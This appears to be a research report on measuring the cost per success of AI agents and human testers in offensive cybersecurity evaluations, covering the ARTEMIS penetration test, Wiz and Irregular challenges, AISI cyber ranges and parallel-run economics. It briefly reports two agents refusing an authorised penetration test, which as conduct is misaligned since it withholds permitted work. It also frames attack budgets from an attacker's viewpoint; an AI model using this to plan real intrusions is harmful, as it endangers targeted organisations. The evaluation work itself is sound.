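### The cost of the twenty attempts

When attempts stop at a limit τ and cost is proportional to time, the average attempt costs the hourly rate multiplied by the restricted mean time. The formula becomes

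cost per success = hourly rate × restricted mean time at τ ÷ share that succeed by τ.

In the invented trial of twenty attempts, an operator costs $60 an hour and an agent costs $18, roughly the rates in the ARTEMIS study below.

| | People alone | Team | Team, operator present a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | $60 | $78 | $33 |
| Restricted mean at 8 hours | 5.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
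| Share that succeed | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per success | $870 | $468 | $198 |
| Cost of successful attempts only | $150 | $312 | $132 |

The last row leaves out the failures. Each success then appears to cost $150 for people working alone and $312 for the team, so working alone looks about half as expensive when it actually costs nearly twice as much per success. People working alone spent 48 of their 58 hours on failures, while the team spent 16 of its 48.

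The agent's price matters less here than the success rate. With an operator present throughout, the team would cost more per success than people alone only if the agent cost more than $85 an hour.

A compromise between the two methods also gives the wrong answer. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes a measure called SP1, which divides the average cost of successful runs by the success rate and so assumes that failures cost as much as successes. In the invented trial, SP1 is $150 ÷ 0.4 = $375 for people alone and $312 ÷ 0.8 = $390 for the team. This wrongly makes people alone look cheaper, because failures lasted eight hours and successes averaged only 2.5 or 4.

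### When attackers should stop

Cost per success depends on the session limit, because failed attempts cost money until someone stops them. With a four-hour limit, people working alone would have had the same four successes and spent four fewer hours on each of the six failures.

| Limit | Alone: hours per success | Alone: cost | Team: hours per success | Team: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.0 | $600 | 5.0 | $390 |
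| 4 hours | 8.5 | $510 | 7.75 | $605 |
| 7 hours | 13.0 | $780 | 5.75 | $449 |
| 8 hours | 14.5 | $870 | 6.0 | $468 |

With a four-hour limit, the team costs more per success than people alone, but with eight hours it costs little more than half as much. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) warns that a comparison of two randomised computer programs can likewise depend entirely on the chosen cutoff time. It is fairer to compare each group at its own best time limit, because a real attacker would choose that limit. People alone cost least per success at four hours ($510) and the team at one hour ($390), a much smaller gap than at eight hours.

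These best limits are too optimistic, though, because they were chosen using the same attempts that their costs were measured on. The team's one-hour figure depends on two early successes in ten attempts. If one of those two people had taken more than an hour, the cost per success at that limit would have been $780. A study should choose the limit using one set of attempts and measure the cost on another.

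Whether stopping early helps depends on how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard is constant, the time limit τ makes no difference. With a mean time of *m*, the restricted mean is m(1 − e^(−τ/m)) and the share of attempts that succeed is 1 − e^(−τ/m), so their ratio, the expected time per success, is always *m*. If the hazard falls, stopping early saves money by abandoning attempts that have become unlikely to succeed. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) identifies heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few runs take extremely long, as an important case where restarting often helps.

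If the hazard rises over time, stopping early increases the work per success. Suppose again that people need three hours to learn the target and then succeed at a constant rate, after four more hours on average. With an eight-hour limit, each success takes 8.2 hours of work. With a four-hour limit, it takes 17.6 hours, because most people run out of time an hour after they finish learning.

Fixed costs also favour longer sessions. If each team attempt in the invented trial needed $100 of preparation, the cost per success would be $890 with a one-hour limit and $593 with an eight-hour limit.

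In real tests, agents' successes often come early. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce attacks on known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, at two settings called Medium and XHigh. At Medium, 90% of the successful runs finished within 39 minutes, while the longest failure ran for five hours. The most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure $31.30. At XHigh, every success came within 34 minutes. A one-hour limit would have lost only two successes, both at Medium. The average cost per case, including failures, was $4.70 at Medium and $4.00 at XHigh, and the limit would have lowered both.

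### The ARTEMIS penetration test

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had people and AI agents attack the same live network and recorded what the main agent cost. In a penetration test, an organisation lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses. The target was a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and the researchers planted no weaknesses in it.

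Ten security professionals took part for a flat fee of $2,000 each. The researchers gave them access to the network for four days and asked them to work at least 10 hours. On the same network, the researchers also tested six existing agent set-ups and ARTEMIS, which they built themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first 10.

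The scores combined the severity of each finding with how hard it was to detect and exploit. The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five of them. Among the other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance, and Codex and two versions of CyAgent stopped early with mostly simple findings.

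Lin and colleagues price ARTEMIS by its model bills over the full 16 hours. The GPT-5 version cost $291.47, or $18.21 an hour, and the mixed version cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. They compare this with $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average US salary of $125,034 spread over a year of 40-hour weeks. The ARTEMIS rates are per hour of elapsed time, although it had nearly three sub-agents running at once on average.

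An hourly rate doesn't measure what the hour produced, but the published scores are enough to calculate the cost per valid finding, assuming that each professional worked exactly ten hours and ARTEMIS spent money at an even rate. The paper's preprint (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists every submission and whether it was judged valid, and its counts match the percentages in the results.

| | Ten professionals | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, mixed models |
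|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 71 | 11 | 11 |
| Valid findings | 69 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost of ten hours | $6,000 | $182 | $590 |
| Cost per valid finding | $87 | $30 | $66 |
| Findings rated critical | 27 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost per critical finding | $222 | $91 | $118 |

The GPT-5 version cost 31% as much as the mixed version, though Lin and colleagues put it at roughly a quarter. They also write that the two versions found a similar number of vulnerabilities, which refers to the 11 submissions each made. Six of the GPT-5 version's submissions were valid, compared with nine of the mixed version's, so it cost about 46% as much per valid finding. The count of critical findings could be off by one, because one professional's listed ratings add up to a severity score of 72 while the results give 64, a difference equal to one critical finding.

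The cost per finding also varied widely around the ten-person average. It was $46 for the two most productive professionals, who had 13 valid findings each, and $200 for two others who had only three each. The mixed version of ARTEMIS therefore cost more per finding than the two most productive people. Because the professionals found many of the same flaws, their 69 valid findings included only 49 distinct ones, so a client who hired all ten would pay $122 per distinct flaw.

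These figures depend on cost assumptions that readers could reasonably change. At the $2,000 the professionals actually received, each of their valid findings cost $290. If most of ARTEMIS's costs came early, its first ten hours cost more than the table assumes. If the whole 16-hour bill fell in the scored period, each valid finding would cost $49 for the GPT-5 version, and the mixed version's $105 would exceed the professionals' $87.

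The largest omission from the study's costs is the labour of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. If the person watching the agents cost $60 an hour for ten hours, a valid finding would cost about $130 with either version of ARTEMIS. The team members watching the agents were computer science students, and at $20 an hour a finding would cost $64 with the GPT-5 version and $88 with the mixed version. At $60 an hour, the GPT-5 version would stay cheaper than the professionals only if supervision took no more than 5.7 of the ten hours, and the mixed version only if it took no more than 3.2.

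A criminal wouldn't employ somebody to keep the agent within the rules, so the lower figures may be closer to an attacker's costs. But an attacker would probably want somebody to watch for detection, and would have to deal with false findings. The GPT-5 version submitted four invalid findings and a duplicate. In one type of error, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. If checking each submission takes an hour at $60, the cost per valid finding rises to $140 for the GPT-5 version, $139 for the mixed version and $149 for the professionals, which nearly eliminates the difference between ARTEMIS and the professionals.

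A low cost per finding can also mean that an agent found only easy flaws. Lin and colleagues give no cost for Codex, but it stopped in under 20 minutes with four valid findings. At anything near ARTEMIS's hourly rate, it would have been by far the cheapest participant, but it ranked eleventh of the fifteen that scored.

Lin and colleagues ran each agent once and say the samples were too small for statistical tests. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. On a defended network, both people and agents would have spent more per finding.

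### The Wiz and Irregular challenges

Wiz Research and Irregular measured cost per success directly, by running agents repeatedly on each of their ten websites and counting the cost of failed runs. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three solved the same nine sites.

| Challenge | Flaw | Expected cost per success | Listed bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeCodeApp | Login bypass | Under $1 | None listed |
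| Nagli Airlines | Exposed interface documentation | Under $1 | $3,000 |
| DeepLeak | Exposed database | Under $1 | None listed |
| Shark | Open directory | $1–10 | $5,000 |
| Logistics XSS | Malicious script stored in a page | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| Fintech S3 | Takeover of cloud storage | Under $1 | $2,000 |
| Content SSRF | Server tricked into making requests | $1–10 | $27,500 |
| GitHub Secrets | Passwords in public code | Never solved | $12,000 |
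| Bank Actuator | Leaked copy of server memory | Under $1 | $4,800 |
| Router Resellers | Faulty session handling | $1–10 | $20,000 |

The gap between a $10 attack and a $27,500 bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw) excludes the cost of finding a vulnerable site, because the agents already knew that each site had a flaw. If only one website in 1,000 has a flaw that the agent can find, and the agent finds it in half of its runs at $2 each, a success costs $4,000 on average. Wiz Research and Irregular consider the economics clearly favourable once an attacker has identified a vulnerable system, but say that mass scanning needs a separate calculation.

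When the agents were given the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked to find whatever they could, each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10, and the agents no longer found all nine. They jumped between sites, tested surface problems and were less likely to follow up a promising lead. A real organisation has far more systems than ten small websites, and most of those systems have no easy flaw, so the increase would probably be larger there.

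The expected cost also differs from the budget an attacker needs to be fairly sure of success. The firms say that four or five runs are likely to find the flag on the three sites with success rates of 30% to 60%. Five runs have a 99% chance of at least one success at the 60% rate, but only an 83% chance at the 30% rate. For a 95% chance at the lower rate, an attacker needs nine runs, which cost about $18, compared with an expected cost of $6.67.

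An experienced penetration tester solved all the challenges before the agents attempted them, to make sure the challenges were fair. The firms don't report how long this took, so their study gives no human cost per success for comparison.

### How uncertain is a cost per success?

Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of successes, and most of its uncertainty comes from the number of successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten runs at $2 each, or $6.67 per success. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from about $3 to $30. The interval is lopsided because halving the success rate doubles the cost, while raising the rate by the same amount lowers the cost by only a third. A symmetric margin around $6.67 would therefore misrepresent the uncertainty.

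Dividing by the two ends of the interval works when every run costs about the same. When successes and failures differ in cost, the analyst can use the bootstrap again, this time redrawing an arm's ten attempts and dividing each draw's total cost by its number of successes.

For people working alone in the invented trial, this gives an interval of about $340 to $4,500 around the estimate of $870. For the team, the interval is about $260 to $900 around $468. To compare the arms, an analyst should draw from both at once and compare the two costs each time. The team costs more than people alone in roughly one draw in seven, so it is still uncertain which arm is cheaper.

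About 0.6% of the draws for people alone contain no successes. The analyst should count these draws as infinitely expensive, because leaving them out would make the upper end of the interval too low.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a paper on a platform for testing optimisation software, use a similar procedure to answer a different question. To simulate a program that restarts after each failure, they draw runs with replacement until one succeeds, then add up the time of every run drawn, including the last. Applied to people working alone in the invented trial, this shows how much the total cost would vary between attackers who kept trying with a new person until one succeeded. Half would pay $600 or less, and one in ten would pay $2,100 or more. Hansen and colleagues caution that the results may depend heavily on when the unsuccessful runs stopped.

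Collecting more attempts would narrow the bootstrap interval around the $870 average, but it would not reduce the variation in how much individual attackers spend before their first success. That variation matters to an attacker with a $1,000 budget, because about a third of such attackers would run out of money before succeeding even if the average were known exactly.

### After zero successes

When no attempt succeeds, Erol and colleagues treat the cost per success as infinite. That is right if success is impossible, but ten failures show only that success is probably rare.

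When every run fails, the average cost of a success may still be lower than the total spent. Suppose ten runs at $2 each all fail, for a total of $20. If the true success rate were 20%, a success would cost $10 on average, and ten failures in a row would still happen about 11% of the time. Saying that the cost exceeds the total spent is therefore too strong, though it is a common suggestion and *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) does so for computing steps.

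A safer limit uses the highest success rate that is still plausible after the failures. With *n* failures and no successes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when *n* is large. For ten failures, it is 26%, so at $2 per attempt the lower limit on cost is about $7.70 per success. After 100 failures, the lower limit on cost is about $68 per success.

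*CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents can work out an attack from a software repair. Six of its tasks involve type-safety flaws, in which a program mistakes one kind of data for another, and agents spent more on these than on any other class. Codex spent an average of $53.76 a task and Claude $30.12, and neither completed an attack. After six failures, the success rate could still be as high as 39%, so at 95% confidence an attack on this kind of flaw costs at least $137 with Codex and $77 with Claude. The totals spent, $323 and $181, are too high to use as lower limits at that confidence.

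Reporting successes per dollar instead of dollars per success avoids dividing by zero when an agent never succeeds. The agent scores zero, and its interval still has a finite upper limit. For Codex on the type-safety tasks, the result would be zero successes per $1,000, with an upper limit of 7.3. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports successful attacks per $1,000 on a benchmark of 869 cases. Its own system scored 18.94 with the model GLM-5.2 ($53 per success) and 8.64 with GLM-5.3 ($116), compared with 4.19 ($239) for GPT-5.5, the strongest competitor.

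A study can also report the cost of reaching an earlier stage. Both agents in *CyberBinGym* reproduced several of the type-safety flaws, meaning they triggered the fault without turning it into an attack. The cost per reproduced flaw is finite, and a defender can learn from it how much an attacker would spend before the hardest step.

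## How do spending limits and parallel runs change the comparison?

A study's success rate and its cost per success both depend on when it stops each attempt. Publishing success as a curve over spending avoids tying the result to one limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculate the curve as

success by budget *x* = attempts that succeeded after spending *x* or less ÷ all attempts.

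If every failure runs to the session limit, this is one minus the survival curve, with money or tokens in place of hours. In the invented trial of twenty attempts, an hour costs $60 for people alone and $78 for the team, which gives these points on the two curves:

| Budget per attempt | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10% | 0% |
| $120 | 20% | 20% |
| $240 | 40% | 40% |
| $390 | 40% | 50% |
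| $480 | 40% | 60% |

The arms can be compared by their success rates at the same budget. After eight hours each, the team had a success rate of 80%, against 40% for people alone, but those eight hours cost $624 for the team and $480 for people alone. With $480 each, the gap shrinks to 60% against 40%.

The other way is to fix the success level and compare budgets. To succeed 40% of the time, people alone need $240 per attempt and the team needs $234. To succeed half the time, the team needs $390, while people alone never reached that rate. Fixing the budget is useful for studying an attacker with a known sum to spend, while fixing the success level is useful for studying how cheap a given capability has become. The second method can't give a cost for an arm that never reaches the chosen level.

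Estimating results for several time limits from one set of attempts assumes that people would have worked the same way under a shorter limit. Somebody with eight hours may spend the first two reading documentation, but would start attacking sooner if they had only four. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and scoring rule in advance, and says that nobody knows how much difference this makes.

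### Comparing an agent with people across budgets

In its July 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR describes several measures that compare an agent with the human curve. Suppose an agent attacks the same target as the people in the invented trial. 30% of its attempts succeed by the time they have cost $5, and the rest never succeed, however much more is spent on them.

- **Human-relative cost at a fixed score** is the human budget for a given success level divided by the agent's. For 30% success, people need $180 and the agent needs $5, so the ratio is 36.
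- The **expenditure horizon** is the highest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people who have the same budget. Here it is $240, where the people's success rate rises to 40%.
- The **expenditure saving** is the largest gap between what people would have to spend to match the agent and what the agent spent. Here it is $175.

METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents' success rates level off at lower spending than people's, so agents do better at low budgets and people do better at high ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people overtake agents. But if the agent had succeeded in 40% of attempts within $5, people would never overtake it in the recorded data, and the horizon would have no finite value. With ten attempts, one more success would raise the agent's rate from 30% to 40%. The same change would raise the human-relative cost only from 36 to 48.

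The same problem affects the team arm. METR also applies these measures to people working with agents, but notes that many of the measures stop being useful if the team beats people alone at every budget. The team in the invented trial comes close to doing so, since people alone lead only at budgets between $60 and $78. The expenditure horizon doesn't reflect that early lead and has no finite value here either.

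Human-relative cost can still be used, but it depends heavily on the chosen success level. It is 0.77 at 10% success, where people alone are cheaper, 1.54 at 20% and 1.03 at 40%. People alone had not reached 50% success by $480, so the ratio there is at least 1.23. The team needed $546 to reach 80%, so the ratio there is known only to be above 0.88, and either arm could be cheaper. The ratio would be constant across levels only if the agent reduced the budget needed for each level by the same factor. The accelerated failure time model makes the same assumption about hours.

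### What a token limit leaves out

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measures how agents working alone perform as they spend more. AISI and Irregular gave the agents far larger allowances than usual. AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens and found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns. They cost under $1 on average for easy challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few hard challenges approaching $100.

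In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further percentage point takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At the lower limit, a success takes about 40 million tokens. At the higher limit, it takes about 130 million, if the success rate rises steadily with each doubling and successful runs stop early. A well-funded attacker who needs to break into one particular system would pay for the longer runs, while an attacker with many possible targets might prefer the shorter ones.

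McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to seven benchmarks, five of them outside cybersecurity. Their hacking data cover 71 CTF challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens and five runs per challenge. The success rates of all ten models were still rising at the limit, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the scores understate what the models could do with more tokens. The agents also got feedback on whether each submitted flag was correct, which is realistic when an attack's success is obvious but less so when it needs checking.

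Newer models solved more challenges, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens. On the CTF challenges, the fitted trend shows the share that a model solved at least twice rising by about 49 percentage points between the oldest model (April 2025) and the newest (April 2026). Output tokens per solved challenge fell to about a quarter. The token figure covers only the challenges each model solved, but McFadyen and colleagues found a similar trend on the challenges that every model could solve.

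### Time horizons measure difficulty, not speed

AISI also summarises its CTF results as a "time horizon", which *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines by the time human experts need for a task. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

The 16 minutes measure how long the expert took, not how long the model took. A model that took two days to solve the reverse-engineering challenge that GPT-5.5 solved in ten minutes would get the same credit towards its horizon. A longer horizon therefore means that an agent can do harder work, as measured by human effort. Determining whether it compromises a target sooner than a person requires knowing the agent's own running time.

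The horizon also depends on the token limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI estimated it at the higher limit.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

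AISI keeps the token limit low partly because the best models would otherwise solve nearly everything, and it couldn't calculate a horizon. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The low limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results don't show what an attacker could achieve by spending more.

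A fixed limit also affects long tasks more than short ones. Across 78 CTF challenges and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a human expert takes. The trend is a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes the expert ten times as long needs five to ten times the tokens. Results vary widely around this trend. Still, an agent that fails a long task under a low limit may simply have run out of tokens.

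### Two simulated networks

The effect of a token limit is clearest on The Last Ones, a cyber range in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a study with a 10-million-token limit would have reported no successes for any model.

With 100 million tokens, the results looked very different. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed it. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in six of ten attempts. All these models started with access to the network, which nobody was defending.

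AISI's curves of steps completed can be misleading because the number of runs changes along them. For three of the older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If the 15 runs averaged ten steps and the five averaged 12, the curve would jump by two steps at 10 million tokens even though no agent had made progress.

McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 per attempt at this range. At that price, three successes in ten attempts would cost about $267 each, though Mythos Preview's tokens may have been priced differently. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $60 an hour would cost $1,200, or 4.5 times as much per success if the expert always succeeds, which nobody has tested. AISI has published a single estimate of human time for the range, not a curve, so a full comparison across budgets isn't possible.

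Success rates can't separate two of the agents tested on a newer range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut off one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

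Both Astra models therefore succeeded on every completed run, but they differed in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, about 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much.

AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, so the times may leave out part of the work of getting in. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

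### Running attempts in parallel

An attacker who wants a faster result can start several runs at once. Suppose again that each run costs $2 and succeeds 30% of the time, and that it takes an hour whether or not it succeeds. On average, retrying until one works costs $6.67 and takes about 3.3 hours. Five runs at once cost $10 and finish in one hour, with a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance that at least one succeeds.

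Making up to five attempts one after another also gives an 83% chance of success, but costs $5.55 on average instead of $10 because the attacker can stop after the first success. Running all five at once costs $4.45 more on average but finishes within an hour instead of taking up to five. If the attacker repeats the parallel batch of five until a run succeeds, the average cost is $12.02 and the average time is 1.2 hours.

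Parallel runs cost more here because the attacker needs only one success, and five runs against the same target produce 1.5 on average. If each run attacks a different target and every success is useful, the cost returns to $6.67 per success and the extra speed is free.

The extra cost can also disappear on a single target if the attacker stops all the runs as soon as one succeeds. Suppose that success times are exponential, with a mean of *m* hours. The chance that one run has not succeeded by time *t* is e^(−t/m). For *k* independent runs, the chance that none has succeeded is

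(e^(−t/m))ᵏ = e^(−kt/m).

This is again an exponential distribution, with a mean of *m/k* instead of *m*. The *k* runs each last *m/k* hours on average, so they still use *m* agent-hours in total, and the expected computing cost doesn't change.

Real attacks usually have a minimum duration, because every run has to scan the network, read the results and carry out the steps in order. If this minimum is *a* hours and the remaining time is exponentially distributed with a mean of *m* hours, the expected time to the first success with *k* parallel runs is *a + m/k* hours, and the expected total computing time is *ka + m* hours. The table compares two kinds of attack that both take four hours on average with a single agent.

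| Agents | No minimum: time | No minimum: agent-hours | One-hour minimum: time | One-hour minimum: agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 | 4 hours | 4 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 4 | 1.75 hours | 7 |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 4 | 1.25 hours | 15 |

With a minimum duration, each extra agent adds an hour of computing, and no number of agents can finish in less than an hour.

The Zero Energy results seem to fit this pattern. The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who started 12 such runs at once and stopped them all at the first success would have finished in about a third of the median time. The 12 runs would have cost roughly $600 to $700 in total, around four times as much as the median run.

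If the times had followed an exponential distribution with the same median, the fastest of 12 runs would have taken about 1.9 hours on average, and it would have taken more than 5.3 hours only about 6% of the time. The gap between 1.9 and 5.3 hours suggests that even a lucky run needs several hours, though the published figures are too few to establish the shape of the distribution.

Parallel runs also help less when they fail for the same reason. The 83% figure assumes that every run has a 30% chance of success on this target. But 30% could instead be an average over many targets, where the agent can never break half of them and breaks the others in 60% of runs. At least one of five runs would then succeed on 99% of the breakable targets, or about 49% of all targets. If the agent always breaks three targets in ten and never breaks the other seven, five runs have the same 30% chance as one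 and cost five times as much.

The simple calculation applies to the websites in the Wiz Research and Irregular test because each success rate comes from repeated runs on the same site. It doesn't apply to an average over a whole benchmark, so readers need the success rate for each target to work out the value of parallel runs.

### One long run or ten short ones?

With a fixed number of tokens, an attacker can also choose between one long run and several shorter ones. As with stopping early, the choice depends on the hazard. Several short runs are more likely to produce a success if the hazard falls over time, and one long run is more likely to if it rises.

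McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They counted a set of ten short runs as a success if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which short runs take the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
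| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs did better than one long run on every benchmark at the largest budget, but often only slightly. On TerminalBench, they needed at least 5 million tokens in total to pull ahead. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on TerminalBench.

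McFadyen and colleagues didn't run this test on hacking tasks. TerminalBench is probably the closest match, since its agents also work through a command line in an environment that keeps its state. If hacking followed the same pattern, ten short runs would be slightly more likely to succeed than one long run and, in parallel, would finish in about a tenth of the time. But this can't hold for long attack chains such as The Last Ones. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail, because no model finished with less than 30 million. With 100 million tokens, three of ten runs succeeded.

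### Choosing comparable limits

The Last Ones also shows how time limits can determine which arm looks better. If AISI's 20-hour estimate is right, most experts would run out of time under the 8-hour limit in RAND's trial or the 10 hours used to score ARTEMIS, but would have time to finish in a 72-hour contest such as NeuroGrid.

| Limit on people | Agent stopped at 10 million tokens | Agent stopped at 100 million tokens |
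|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 hours | Neither finishes | Agent ahead |
| 72 hours | People ahead | Depends on how many people succeed |

Giving the human and AI arms of a study the same time limit isn't necessarily fair, because agents may stop early. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a test in which agents have ten hours to train a language model further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. A study that gives both arms ten hours may therefore be comparing ten hours of human work with three hours of agent work. It should report the time and money each arm used, and could restart agents that stop early.

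Money is a better common unit because it can include labour, tokens and infrastructure. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests measuring an agent's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. A person's cost rises linearly with the length of the task. Redwood Research expects an agent's cost to rise linearly at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of what the agent can do.

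Relative to what a human expert costs, a fixed token limit is much stricter on long tasks. If a 100-million-token attempt costs $80, or $0.80 per million tokens, a limit of 2.5 million tokens costs $2. That is about 12% of the $16 an expert costs for a 16-minute task, but less than 0.3% of the $720 for a 12-hour one. A limit of 10% of the human cost would give the agent $1.60 for the first task and $72 for the second. Scaling the limit this way also fits AISI's finding that the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to expert time.

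Token counts alone don't determine cost, because the price of a token varies. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens, nearly three times the price assumed here. At these prices, using 100 million tokens would cost about $230 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $80 with the other model.

Equal spending may not be the right basis for comparison if the attacker is short of time. An attacker with three hours can't spend $480 on human labour for one attempt unless several people work at once, but can spend it on agents running in parallel. A study of urgent attacks should give the human and AI arms the same elapsed time and let each divide its budget among any number of parallel attempts. A study of mass attacks should fix the total budget and count successes over many targets.

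Researchers should run both arms well past their chosen limits if they can afford to, so that they can compare the arms at several budgets and see whether either arm's success rate was still rising. AISI is working on a similar idea, a "minimum informative budget", which it finds by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. Human arms need the same check, because a success rate from an eight-hour session understates what people can do if many were still making progress when the session ended.

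## How much time and labour do real attackers have and use?

Real attackers don't face the session limits set in laboratory tests. They can exploit a flaw until defenders fix it, and they can work inside a network until someone notices and removes them. Attacking faster matters mainly if it lets them finish before one of these deadlines.

Most of the available figures come from security companies' reports on their own clients, such as CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, Sophos' *Active Adversary Report 2026* and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*. The Mandiant report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, adds Mandiant's estimate of how soon attackers exploit new flaws.

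Two other data sets cover more than one company's clients. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a list of exploited flaws that the security company VulnCheck compiles from many outside reports. Verizon's annual breach report pools data from many contributors. SecurityWeek (2026) gives the report's headline patching figures, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains the records that Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied for it. Both VulnCheck and Qualys sell products that help organisations manage flaws.

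| Clock | Latest figure | Starts | Stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Median 80 days, first half of 2026 | Flaw enters the public catalogue | First evidence of exploitation | Garrity |
| Exploitation | Mean −7 days, 2025 | Patch comes out | First exploitation | Kutscher |
| Movement | Average 29 minutes, 2025 | First access | Attacker reaches another machine | CrowdStrike |
| Detection | Median 14 days, 2025 | Compromise | Detection | Mandiant |
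| Detection | Median 3 days, year to October 2025 | Compromise | Detection | Sophos |
| Patching | 35% still open after 28 days, 2025 | US government lists the flaw as exploited | Fix | Abbasi |
| Patching | Median 43 days, 2025 | Not stated | Full patching | SecurityWeek |

### From disclosure to exploitation

The two exploitation figures are 87 days apart, partly because they use different starting points. A negative time means attackers used the flaw before a patch existed, making it a zero-day. They also use different averages. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days and the median is 10 days.

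Other companies report different exploitation windows. Rapid7 (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5, but it measures to the date when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports an average of 44 days for 2025 from the company Flashpoint, which classes more than 80% of the flaws exploited over four years as already having a patch or workaround. By contrast, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample were zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024). Anyone who compares an agent's speed with "the exploitation window" can therefore choose a window from −7 to 80 days.

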